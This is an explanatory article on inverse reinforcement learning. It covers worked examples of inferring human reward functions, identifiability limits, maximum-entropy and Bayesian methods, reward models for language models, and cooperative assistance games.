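# Inferring human preferences by inverse reinforcement learning when people and AI systems learn together, and why it is hard to scale

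## Rewards, preferences and what it means to learn together

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for working out what an agent, usually a person, wants by observing what it does. These methods produce a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action to represent how much the agent wants it. Much of the interest in IRL arises because such rules are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but a good merge also leaves enough room in front and behind, and balancing these aims takes a lot of tuning. IRL instead infers the reward function from recordings of people who merge well. In an early and well-known application, researchers used recorded flight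 data to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

In that case, the machine studied one expert from the outside. Researchers know much less about people and AI systems that work side by side and adapt to each other, and even less about large groups of both. The same vocabulary covers all these cases, and the example of a household robot sharing a kitchen with one person is enough to introduce it.

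### A robot in a kitchen

The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, such as where the robot and the person stand, which pans are on the hob, and whether the kettle is full. An *action* is what an agent does at one moment, such as stepping left or lifting the kettle. A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. The reward function might give the robot 1 for bringing tea to the table and 0 for everything else. The states, actions and reward function, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting over time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the kitchen got into that state.

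Rewards are also *discounted*, so that later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full amount, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, tea one step away counts for 0.9 of its full reward, and tea ten steps away for about 0.35. A robot with this reward function therefore earns more by hurrying, and its total reward stays finite even if it runs forever.

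Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example small enough to do by hand. An agent crosses a corridor of three cells and earns 1 on entering the right-hand cell, where the task ends. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it stood, and γ is 0.9. Put the tea table in the right-hand cell and the agent is the robot. The *value* of a cell is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there onwards. In the middle cell, heading right, it either collects 1 or finds itself in the same place one step later:

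V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle)

This gives 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. From the left-hand cell a successful step leads only to the middle, so

V(left) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(middle) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(left)

which comes to about 0.857. The best policy is to head right from both cells.

Ordinary *reinforcement learning* finds such a policy by trial and error when the robot does not know the odds beforehand. It takes rewards as input and produces behaviour as output. With a single agent, each state has exactly one optimal value, and some policy without randomness attains it.

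### Running the calculation backwards

IRL works in the opposite direction. The robot has a record of the person's states and actions (onions at half past six, kettle on at seven) and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Copying the person's policy would be enough for some purposes, but a copied policy fits only one kitchen. If someone moves the kettle, a robot following the copied policy goes to an empty shelf, even though the person still wants tea at seven. Arora and Doshi give this as a main reason to prefer learning rewards, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies.

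The reward function inferred from a person's behaviour is rarely unique. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and that set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Behaviour can also be ambiguous because different goals share the same steps. In the cooking experiment of *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot has no complete recipe and must infer the intended meal from what the person does, but many dishes involve chopping vegetables and boiling water. Watching for longer will usually settle which dish the person is making, but it can't rule out the zero reward.

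According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), IRL typically assumes that a reward function describes the person's preferences, a Markov decision process describes the environment, and a fixed policy describes the person's behaviour. When a person and a robot share a kitchen, the fixed-policy assumption is probably the first to fail, because the person stops fetching onions once the robot starts fetching them.

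### From choices to preferences

The terms "preference", "reward", "choice" and "vote" are easily confused, and the differences between them matter. A *preference* is a ranking, such as tea above coffee. A *reward function* represents that ranking with numbers. Garrido-Merchán notes that the standard graduate text in game theory starts from the ranking and treats the numbers as one way to represent it, which works only if the preferences are regular enough. The size of the numbers means little in itself, since multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the best policy.

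An *observed choice* is an event, such as a person taking coffee on Tuesday. A *vote* is also a choice, but from a list that somebody else drew up, and usually about an arrangement that will bind other people too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) distinguishes between explicit and implicit sets of options. The options on a ballot are explicit, but when a person chooses from an open fridge, the robot has to guess which options they were choosing from. If it wrongly assumes that they had seen the milk behind the juice, it will draw the wrong conclusion about their preference for milk.

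Inferring a preference from a choice requires a model of how people choose. The usual model is *noisily rational choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, choice is completely random at β = 0 and becomes perfectly optimal as β grows without limit. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee 1, they choose tea about 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5.

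If the robot sees a person choose tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100, it infers that tea is worth 1 more than coffee if it assumes β = 1, but only 0.2 more if it assumes β = 5. For a single person with a constant β, this difference only changes the scale of the rewards and is harmless. It becomes a problem when the robot has to weigh one household member's wishes against another's, because someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can leave the same record as someone with a weak preference who chooses carefully.

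People also make systematic errors, such as forgetting things or making plans they don't follow when the time comes. A robot that assumes people are noisily rational would infer that someone who forgets to buy milk every week does not want milk. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Someone who eats biscuits at midnight may want biscuits and plan well, may want to avoid biscuits and reliably pick the worst available action, or may want nothing in particular and eat them out of habit. All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so more observation cannot show which is correct.

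The theorem is less damning in practice than it sounds, because it covers an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan, and every real observer assumes something. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions an AI system could use too. But the theorem does show that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. The argument concerns actions, but it applies equally to votes. Someone may vote for their second choice because their first has no chance, or for a scheme they think is fair although it costs them money.

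### Several agents at once

Suppose the robot now cooks too. We can model this as a *Markov game*, in which several agents act over time and both the next state and each agent's reward depend on what everyone does. A *joint action* is the combination of actions that all agents take at one moment, such as the person filling the kettle while the robot opens the tea tin. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that each agent's reward function takes the whole joint action as its input. For example, the person's reward for reaching for the hob is lower if the robot's arm is already there.

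The person's best policy therefore depends on the robot's policy. The standard replacement for an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In symbols, for every state, every agent i and every alternative policy π′ for i, V_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ V_i(π′, π_others).

An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. The example here is a game that Garrido-Merchán uses, with dishes replacing the numbered actions. The person and the robot each start one of three dishes without consulting the other, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

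| | Robot: roast | Robot: pasta | Robot: sandwiches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: roast | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Person: pasta | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Person: sandwiches | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Any matching pair is an equilibrium. If both agents are making sandwiches and one switches alone, the payoff falls from 4 to 0, even though switching together to the roast would raise it to 10. Two agents that each learn from their own results settle on sandwiches, because while the other agent is still trying things at random, making sandwiches earns 1.33 on average, while starting the roast earns −3.33 and pasta −4.67. An observer who took the sandwiches as a sign of what the household likes best would be wrong, even though neither agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

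According to Garrido-Merchán, single-agent methods work while the other agent's policy stays fixed, because we can then treat that agent as part of the kitchen, like a door that sometimes sticks. They fail when both agents are learning at once, because the odds that each is trying to estimate keep changing.

The Markov game also leaves open how each player chooses. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) models AI agents as maximising expected reward and human players as following prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people misjudge probabilities. It then examines whether such a mixed group settles into an equilibrium. Anyone who wants to infer rewards from a shared task also has to assume how the human players choose, and everything they infer depends on that assumption.

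### Watching, acting together, adapting

*Human-AI co-training* is training in which people's behaviour shapes the AI system while the system's behaviour shapes what people do next. It is different from the older machine learning method called co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998 for data with few labels. In that method the two learners are both classifiers, and no person adapts. Each classifier looks at different features of the same examples, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it, and supplies labels for the other.

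People and machines can learn about each other in three arrangements, each of which gives different evidence about preferences. In the simplest, the machine only watches. The robot observes for a month while the person cooks as they always have. Standard IRL applies here, with its usual assumptions.

When a person and a robot work on the same task, the robot's actions affect the evidence about the person's preferences. A person who leaves the onions alone may dislike onions, or may have left them for the robot after seeing it pick up the knife. The robot can act in ways that draw out informative responses, but it must account for its own behavior when interpreting every human action.

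Over repeated rounds the two can also adapt to each other, which is where co-training in the full sense begins. The person learns that the robot always washes up and stops rinsing plates. The robot infers from the unrinsed plates that the person does not mind mess and lowers its own standards, and the person adjusts again. After a few months, the robot's early records describe habits the person no longer has. Adaptation also gives one side a way to steer the other. Garrido-Merchán recounts a 2012 result by Press and Dyson on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. A strategy defined by only four fixed numbers can force an unequal split of the gains on its opponent, and an opponent that adapts to raise its own score ends up at the outcome the strategy's designer chose.

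Researchers have studied mutual adaptation since at least 2002. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a scoping review, lists a study from that year in which a user and a lifelike software agent learned to interpret each other through a game. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) surveys later approaches, including training in which a person and a robot swap roles, and notes that recent work has moved away from fixed teacher and learner roles. In its own framework, the human and the AI develop a shared set of signs, and neither side's proposals count as authoritative.

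Few studies yet follow both people and AI systems as they adapt. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that 23 used one-off designs in which neither side adapts. In 12 the people adapted to the AI system, in 8 the system adapted to the people, and in 7 both adapted. Only 11 observed more than a single episode. The proportions are a rough guide, because they chose works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than the whole literature. A one-off design cannot detect mutual adaptation however many people take part, and most of the reviewed works did not study it, although it is the case where inferring preferences is hardest.

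Here, "Democratic AI" means the research method that DeepMind introduced in 2022, in which an AI system learns to win people's votes. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for AI whose development, alignment and governance are influenced or controlled by democratic processes.

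## How a reward function is recovered from one person's behaviour

When a machine only observes a person, most IRL methods follow the same loop. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are records of the states the person was in and the actions they took there. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, predicts how someone with that reward function would behave, and compares the prediction with the demonstrations. It then adjusts the candidate to reduce the difference and repeats the process until the prediction matches the demonstrations.

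The smallest possible case has one state and two actions, A and B. A person chooses between them a hundred times and picks A 80 times. If Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and the person's choices are noisily rational with β = 1, the predicted share of A is 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). The algorithm starts with Δ = 0, which predicts 50%. This is 0.3 below the observed share, so the algorithm adds 0.3 to Δ. The prediction rises to 57%, which is still 0.23 too low, and adding 0.23 to Δ raises it to 63%. The corrections shrink towards zero as the prediction approaches 80%. There, Δ = ln 4, or about 1.39, because Δ is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, which are 4 to 1.

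A reward function is harder to recover when the task has many steps, because testing each candidate requires solving a whole planning problem to predict the person's behaviour. The search can also end with a wrong reward function that matches the observed behaviour perfectly.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person acts optimally and described every reward function for which that would be true. This is the *feasible reward set*. The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for a lecture course. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Then the person collects the same reward now whatever they do, and their choice can only be about where to go next. Their action a* is optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those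 any other action leads to:

Σ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

The values V are weighted sums of the rewards, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each action the person did not choose in each state. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because each becomes 0 ≥ 0. Doubling a feasible reward function, or adding two together, gives another feasible one.

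Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among reward functions that explain the same behaviour. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), they chose the one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the choice is not based on evidence about the person, who may only slightly prefer what they do to what they could have done.

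Other wrong answers are harder to spot than a reward of zero everywhere. In the three-cell corridor, now with every step succeeding and waiting allowed, the person walks right and earns 1 on reaching the tea table, with γ = 0.9. A different reward function gives 9 for stepping into the middle cell, −1 for each moment spent waiting there, −10 for stepping back out to the left, and −9 for reaching the table. Walking right is still the best policy. From the middle cell, going to the table yields −9, while waiting forever yields −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. From the left-hand cell, walking right is worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward function. An observer who settled on this second reward function would believe that the person hates arriving at the table.

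The example uses *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere, so the person gets extra reward on entering the cell and loses it again on leaving. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, so someone watching this corridor cannot tell the two reward functions apart, however long they watch.

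### Maximum entropy

People also make mistakes, and after a few of them there may be no sensible reward function that makes their recorded behaviour optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by trying to match the expert's performance rather than identify the expert's reward function. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the task. If a machine's behaviour has the same feature totals as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore performs nearly as well as the expert, which is enough for driving a car. But it may never find the expert's reward function, so it is unsuitable for learning what the driver wants.

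Matching the totals leaves a choice too, because many different mixtures of behaviour share the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, picked the most random distribution over paths that still matches, on the grounds that anything less random would build in preferences for which the record gives no evidence. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

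P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) adds up the numerator over all paths so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is noisily rational choice between whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights. The best weights maximise the log-likelihood, L(θ) = Σ log P(path | θ), summed over the demonstrated paths. Its gradient, averaged over the demonstrations, is

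∇L(θ) = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

If taxi drivers drive more motorway miles than the current weights predict, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The corrections of 0.3 and 0.23 in the A-or-B example were steps along this gradient, with "picked A" as the only feature. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected totals without listing every path, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. One backward pass through the task gives the probability of each action in each state, and one forward pass then gives how often the person is expected to visit each state.

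"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. A model that also learned the drivers' preferences, but placed the noise in each turn instead of in the whole route, reached 77.7%. So most of the gain came from learning the drivers' preferences, and little came from the maximum entropy principle. The test measured how well the model predicted routes, and a wrong reward function can still predict them well.

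The turn-by-turn model can lead an observer to infer different preferences from the same behaviour. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the station, and two of them begin with the same turn. If people choose between whole routes, each route gets a third of the trips. If they choose turn by turn, the route that stands alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each. An observer who assumes the wrong model will infer that drivers like or dislike the lone route when they do neither.

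When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an exact algorithm that learned rewards better than the approximate algorithms did. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains a variant called *maximum causal entropy*, which was the most popular form of IRL at the time. It assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in their actions.

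### Bayesian and adversarial versions

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability for every reward function R. They start from a prior P(R) and update it on each action in the record:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), with P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward function. The product is valid only if the person follows a fixed policy and is not exploring, so it does not apply to people who are still learning the task.

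The prior makes explicit the assumptions that were previously built into a tie-breaking rule. A Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, fits if most situations probably matter little to the person. For a task with a few goals, a better prior puts most rewards at one extreme or the other. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the record fully specifies an optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. They preferred to report the average reward function because posterior distributions often have several separate peaks. They also showed that planning for the average minimises the expected loss. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, although the demonstrators were simple learning programs, not people.

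Adversarial IRL replaces the explicit comparison with a classifier. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the machine's. Its estimated probability D that a sample came from the expert supplies the reward, for example log D. Training alternates between improving the machine's policy on that reward and retraining the discriminator on the policy's new behaviour. The approach suits large problems because it avoids solving the planning problem from scratch for every candidate reward function. It is weaker for learning preferences, because once the machine's behaviour matches the expert's, the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for everything and the reward is the same for every action.

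### Strong preferences and careless choices

For the person who picked A in 80 of 100 tries, the likelihood of the record is p^80 × (1 − p)^20, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−βΔ) and Δ is the reward difference. The likelihood depends only on the product βΔ, and the best fit is βΔ = ln 4. If β is unknown, a careful person (β = 5, Δ = 0.28) and a careless one (β = 0.1, Δ = 13.9) therefore fit equally well, as in the tea and coffee example.

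More tries give a more precise estimate of the product βΔ but do not separate β from Δ. With 100 tries, a 95% confidence interval for βΔ runs from about 0.90 to 1.88, and with 10,000 tries and the same proportion of each choice, it narrows to between 1.34 and 1.44. A Bayesian who starts out thinking the careful person is twice as likely as the careless one will still think so after 10,000 choices.

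Measuring rewards in money can fix their scale. If the person is indifferent between A and B plus £2, then A is worth £2 more to them than B, and β is 0.69 per pound. This assumes that rewards add up and that each pound is worth the same to the person. Comparing two people this way also requires assuming that a pound is worth as much to one as to the other.

### What a second environment adds

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would pin it down, up to harmless changes. Suppose an observer knows β, the discount factor and the odds of every next state, and has watched for long enough to know the person's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues showed that, for a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

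R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. In a kitchen with 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per state. An action can attract someone because it is rewarding now or because of where it leads, and their choices depend only on the total.

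Observing a second person with the same reward function but a different discount factor helps to separate the two parts, because that person gives the same weight to the present but a different weight to what follows. A change in the environment can also help to separate them. In the kitchen example, two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown values, and Cao and colleagues proved that if the two settings differ enough, the reward function is identifiable up to an additive constant. They warn that the equations can be poorly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards.

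The condition "differ enough" was hard to check until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) introduced a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They stack the two sets of transition probabilities into one matrix, whose rank must be one less than twice the number of states. They tried this on two versions of a grid of 100 squares, where moves went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The pair passed the test, and they recovered the true reward function up to a constant. Keeping the grid the same and changing only the discount factor also worked.

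They also found that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if part of the state changes by itself, like the weather. A person may love sunny mornings, but if nothing they do affects the sun, their choices won't reveal it. This gap is often harmless, because a preference about something no action can affect doesn't change which action is best. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts under different winds were enough to plan optimally under a new wind, although the reward function remained unknown.

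Restricting the candidate reward functions helps more. Rolland and colleagues took a standard model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and a productivity level outside the firm's control. The rank was 552 and identification needs 799, so the reward could not be identified. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. The result then depends on choosing the right features, because if the person cares about something that is not on the list, the method will attribute that concern to a feature that is.

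Observing someone in a second environment is a realistic requirement. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person before and after their surroundings change, for example when somebody moves the kettle. The person must want the same things as before and must have fully adapted to the new layout, and the observer must still know how the person chooses.

### Preferences or mistakes

The theorem from the last section applies to what we know about how someone chooses. If the planner (whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour) can be anything, then so can the reward function, because one possible planner outputs the observed behaviour whatever rewards it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, will not solve this problem.

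Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Suppose we had this program for a person's real biases and wishes. Adding one instruction, "run the planner on the rewards", gives a program for the person's behaviour. A second short instruction turns that into an empty explanation of the behaviour, such as that the person "wants nothing and acts this way regardless" or "wants, in each state, exactly the action taken". The simplest empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one. It is probably shorter, because the true one has to record many facts about bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that it is shorter as a conjecture, supported by evidence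 that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers.

Simplicity does not rule out the reversed explanation either, in which the midnight biscuit eater wants to avoid biscuits. That explanation flips the sign of every reward and gives the person a planner that flips the signs back before planning. It predicts identical behaviour, and the program that encodes it is only slightly longer. Observing the person in new environments doesn't help, because the two flips cancel in every environment.

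An AI system therefore needs more than a preference for simple explanations. How much it has to assume about people's mistakes is an open question, but the results in *Human irrationality* (2021) are fairly encouraging. When the robot modelled irrational people as noisily rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its prior. But it did significantly better with a rough model that got only the type of irrationality right. With an accurate model, irrational behaviour could even be more informative than rational behaviour. For example, someone who can't pass a biscuit tin without stopping reveals a liking for biscuits that a more disciplined person wouldn't show.

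### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of how a person chooses will ever be perfect, so it matters how sensitive the inferred rewards are to errors in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses this for the standard models with unlimited data. Assuming that people are optimal tolerates no error. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. If the aim is only to find the right optimal policies, it is enough that the person takes the best action more often than any other in each state, whatever form the noise takes. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong value of β. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates more error than optimality but less than noisy rationality.

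None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for the next state. The corridor shows the effect of a wrong discount factor. The odd reward function, which gives 9 for entering the middle cell, fits the person's behaviour perfectly at γ = 0.9. But a robot that plans with the same rewards at γ = 0.5 loses only 2 by waiting in the middle forever, and would still lose 9 by going to the table, so it walks to the middle cell and stays there. This is a problem because researchers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily. However, the result concerns exact agreement, and a small error in γ may well do only a little harm.

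Skalse and Abate returned to the problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Using a measure of distance between reward functions, they concluded that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that under certain conditions a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the reward. This held for both simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. Skalse and Abate object that the 2022 proofs assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and often also assume strong log-concavity, a technical condition that may not hold in ordinary cases.

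The two papers also measure error differently, which seems to explain much of their disagreement. If one person picks A 50.1% of the time and another picks it 49.9% of the time, their behaviour is almost the same. When β is known, the rewards inferred for them are also almost equal, so the 2022 paper's measure gives a tiny error. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and compares how the rewards rank policies. The two people's rewards rank them in opposite orders, so the error is as large as it can be. If both people really are nearly indifferent, the 2022 paper's measure is the sensible one, since a robot that mistakes which option they prefer does them almost no harm. But a person who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly also picks A about half the time, so an observer who doesn't know β cannot tell whether the mistake is trivial or serious.

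### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models apply a shorter version of the same inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices under the rule

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

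This is the A-or-B example with β = 1, and the gradient is again the observed choice minus the predicted one. The language model is then trained to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Each comparison is a one-step task. The person's choice leads to no further states, so the discount factor and the probabilities of the next state no longer matter and can't cause errors. Instead of one free number per state, there is now one per prompt, because adding 5 to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless if the model only has to choose between responses to that prompt. The problems of strength and error remain. For example, a rater who picks the longer answer out of haste leaves the same record as one who wants long answers.

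*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the whole field of language-model alignment as a form of IRL. Some recent methods drop the comparisons and learn a reward from examples of good responses, as classical IRL does. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use the adversarial version and keep the reward simple enough to inspect. Their discriminator uses only eight features of a response, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the mix of topics. They refit the discriminator on the language model's latest responses as the model changes.

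They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 4,000 demonstrations written for either adults or children. The usual way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them. Leaving out ties, fine-tuning alone beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, and training on the inferred reward alone beat it in 72.1%. Fine-tuning followed by training on the inferred reward reached 85.8%. When they replaced the inferred reward in that second step with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the figure fell to 73.8%. So the demonstrations contained information about how to weigh the features that fine-tuning alone had not fully captured.

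However, a discriminator that recognised demonstrations well did not necessarily judge quality well. In a separate test with a larger model, Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators separated demonstrations from the model's own responses well, but when they picked the best of 16 responses from that model, their choice beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and the responses were judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these win rates measure how well the method captured one language model's style, as judged by another.

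## Inferring preferences while acting in the same task

Standard IRL assumes that people behave as if no machine were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a helpful robot needs a different approach. First, a robot that learns a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself every morning, when it should try to get coffee for the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently and in silence teaches the robot poorly. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare beans are, and the robot would ask about the button with the steam symbol, but standard IRL does not model this kind of teaching or asking.

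### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a Markov game with two players and one reward function, which they call cooperative IRL. Most later work calls it an *assistance game*. It consists of

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. If the human's actual preferences are θ, both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) at each step. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and preferences, and γ is the discount factor. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. Because both receive the same reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from helping it learn, without a separate reward for either.

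Planning for two players with private information is usually extremely hard because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. General algorithms take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, though, the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person an instruction for each possible θ, such as "if you prefer tea, fill the kettle; if you prefer coffee, grind the beans". This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent that cannot see the whole state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so a kitchen with 100 states and 10 possible preferences gives 1,000 hidden states.

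The reduction also shows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, which is the probability it gives to each θ. The robot can therefore forget the rest of the history. But the coordinator is hypothetical, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot program a real person to follow an agreed policy.

### Why a good demonstration can be a bad lesson

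In their main example, which is small enough to check by hand, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item they prefer. If θ is 0.49, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot running IRL infers that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each item, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot's would have been worth 4.1 more. A person who takes the robot into account makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person acting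 alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So even when the robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one is not always the person's best policy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone. They drew 500 random reward functions and had the robot learn by maximum entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good squares, and the robot lost significantly less reward afterwards. The robot learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. It learned nothing if it assumed they were pure noise, and if it assumed they were perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

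The robot can gain too, by expecting the person to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as they would alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must then place their block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

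b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 this is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and completes it from the side. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that produces the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

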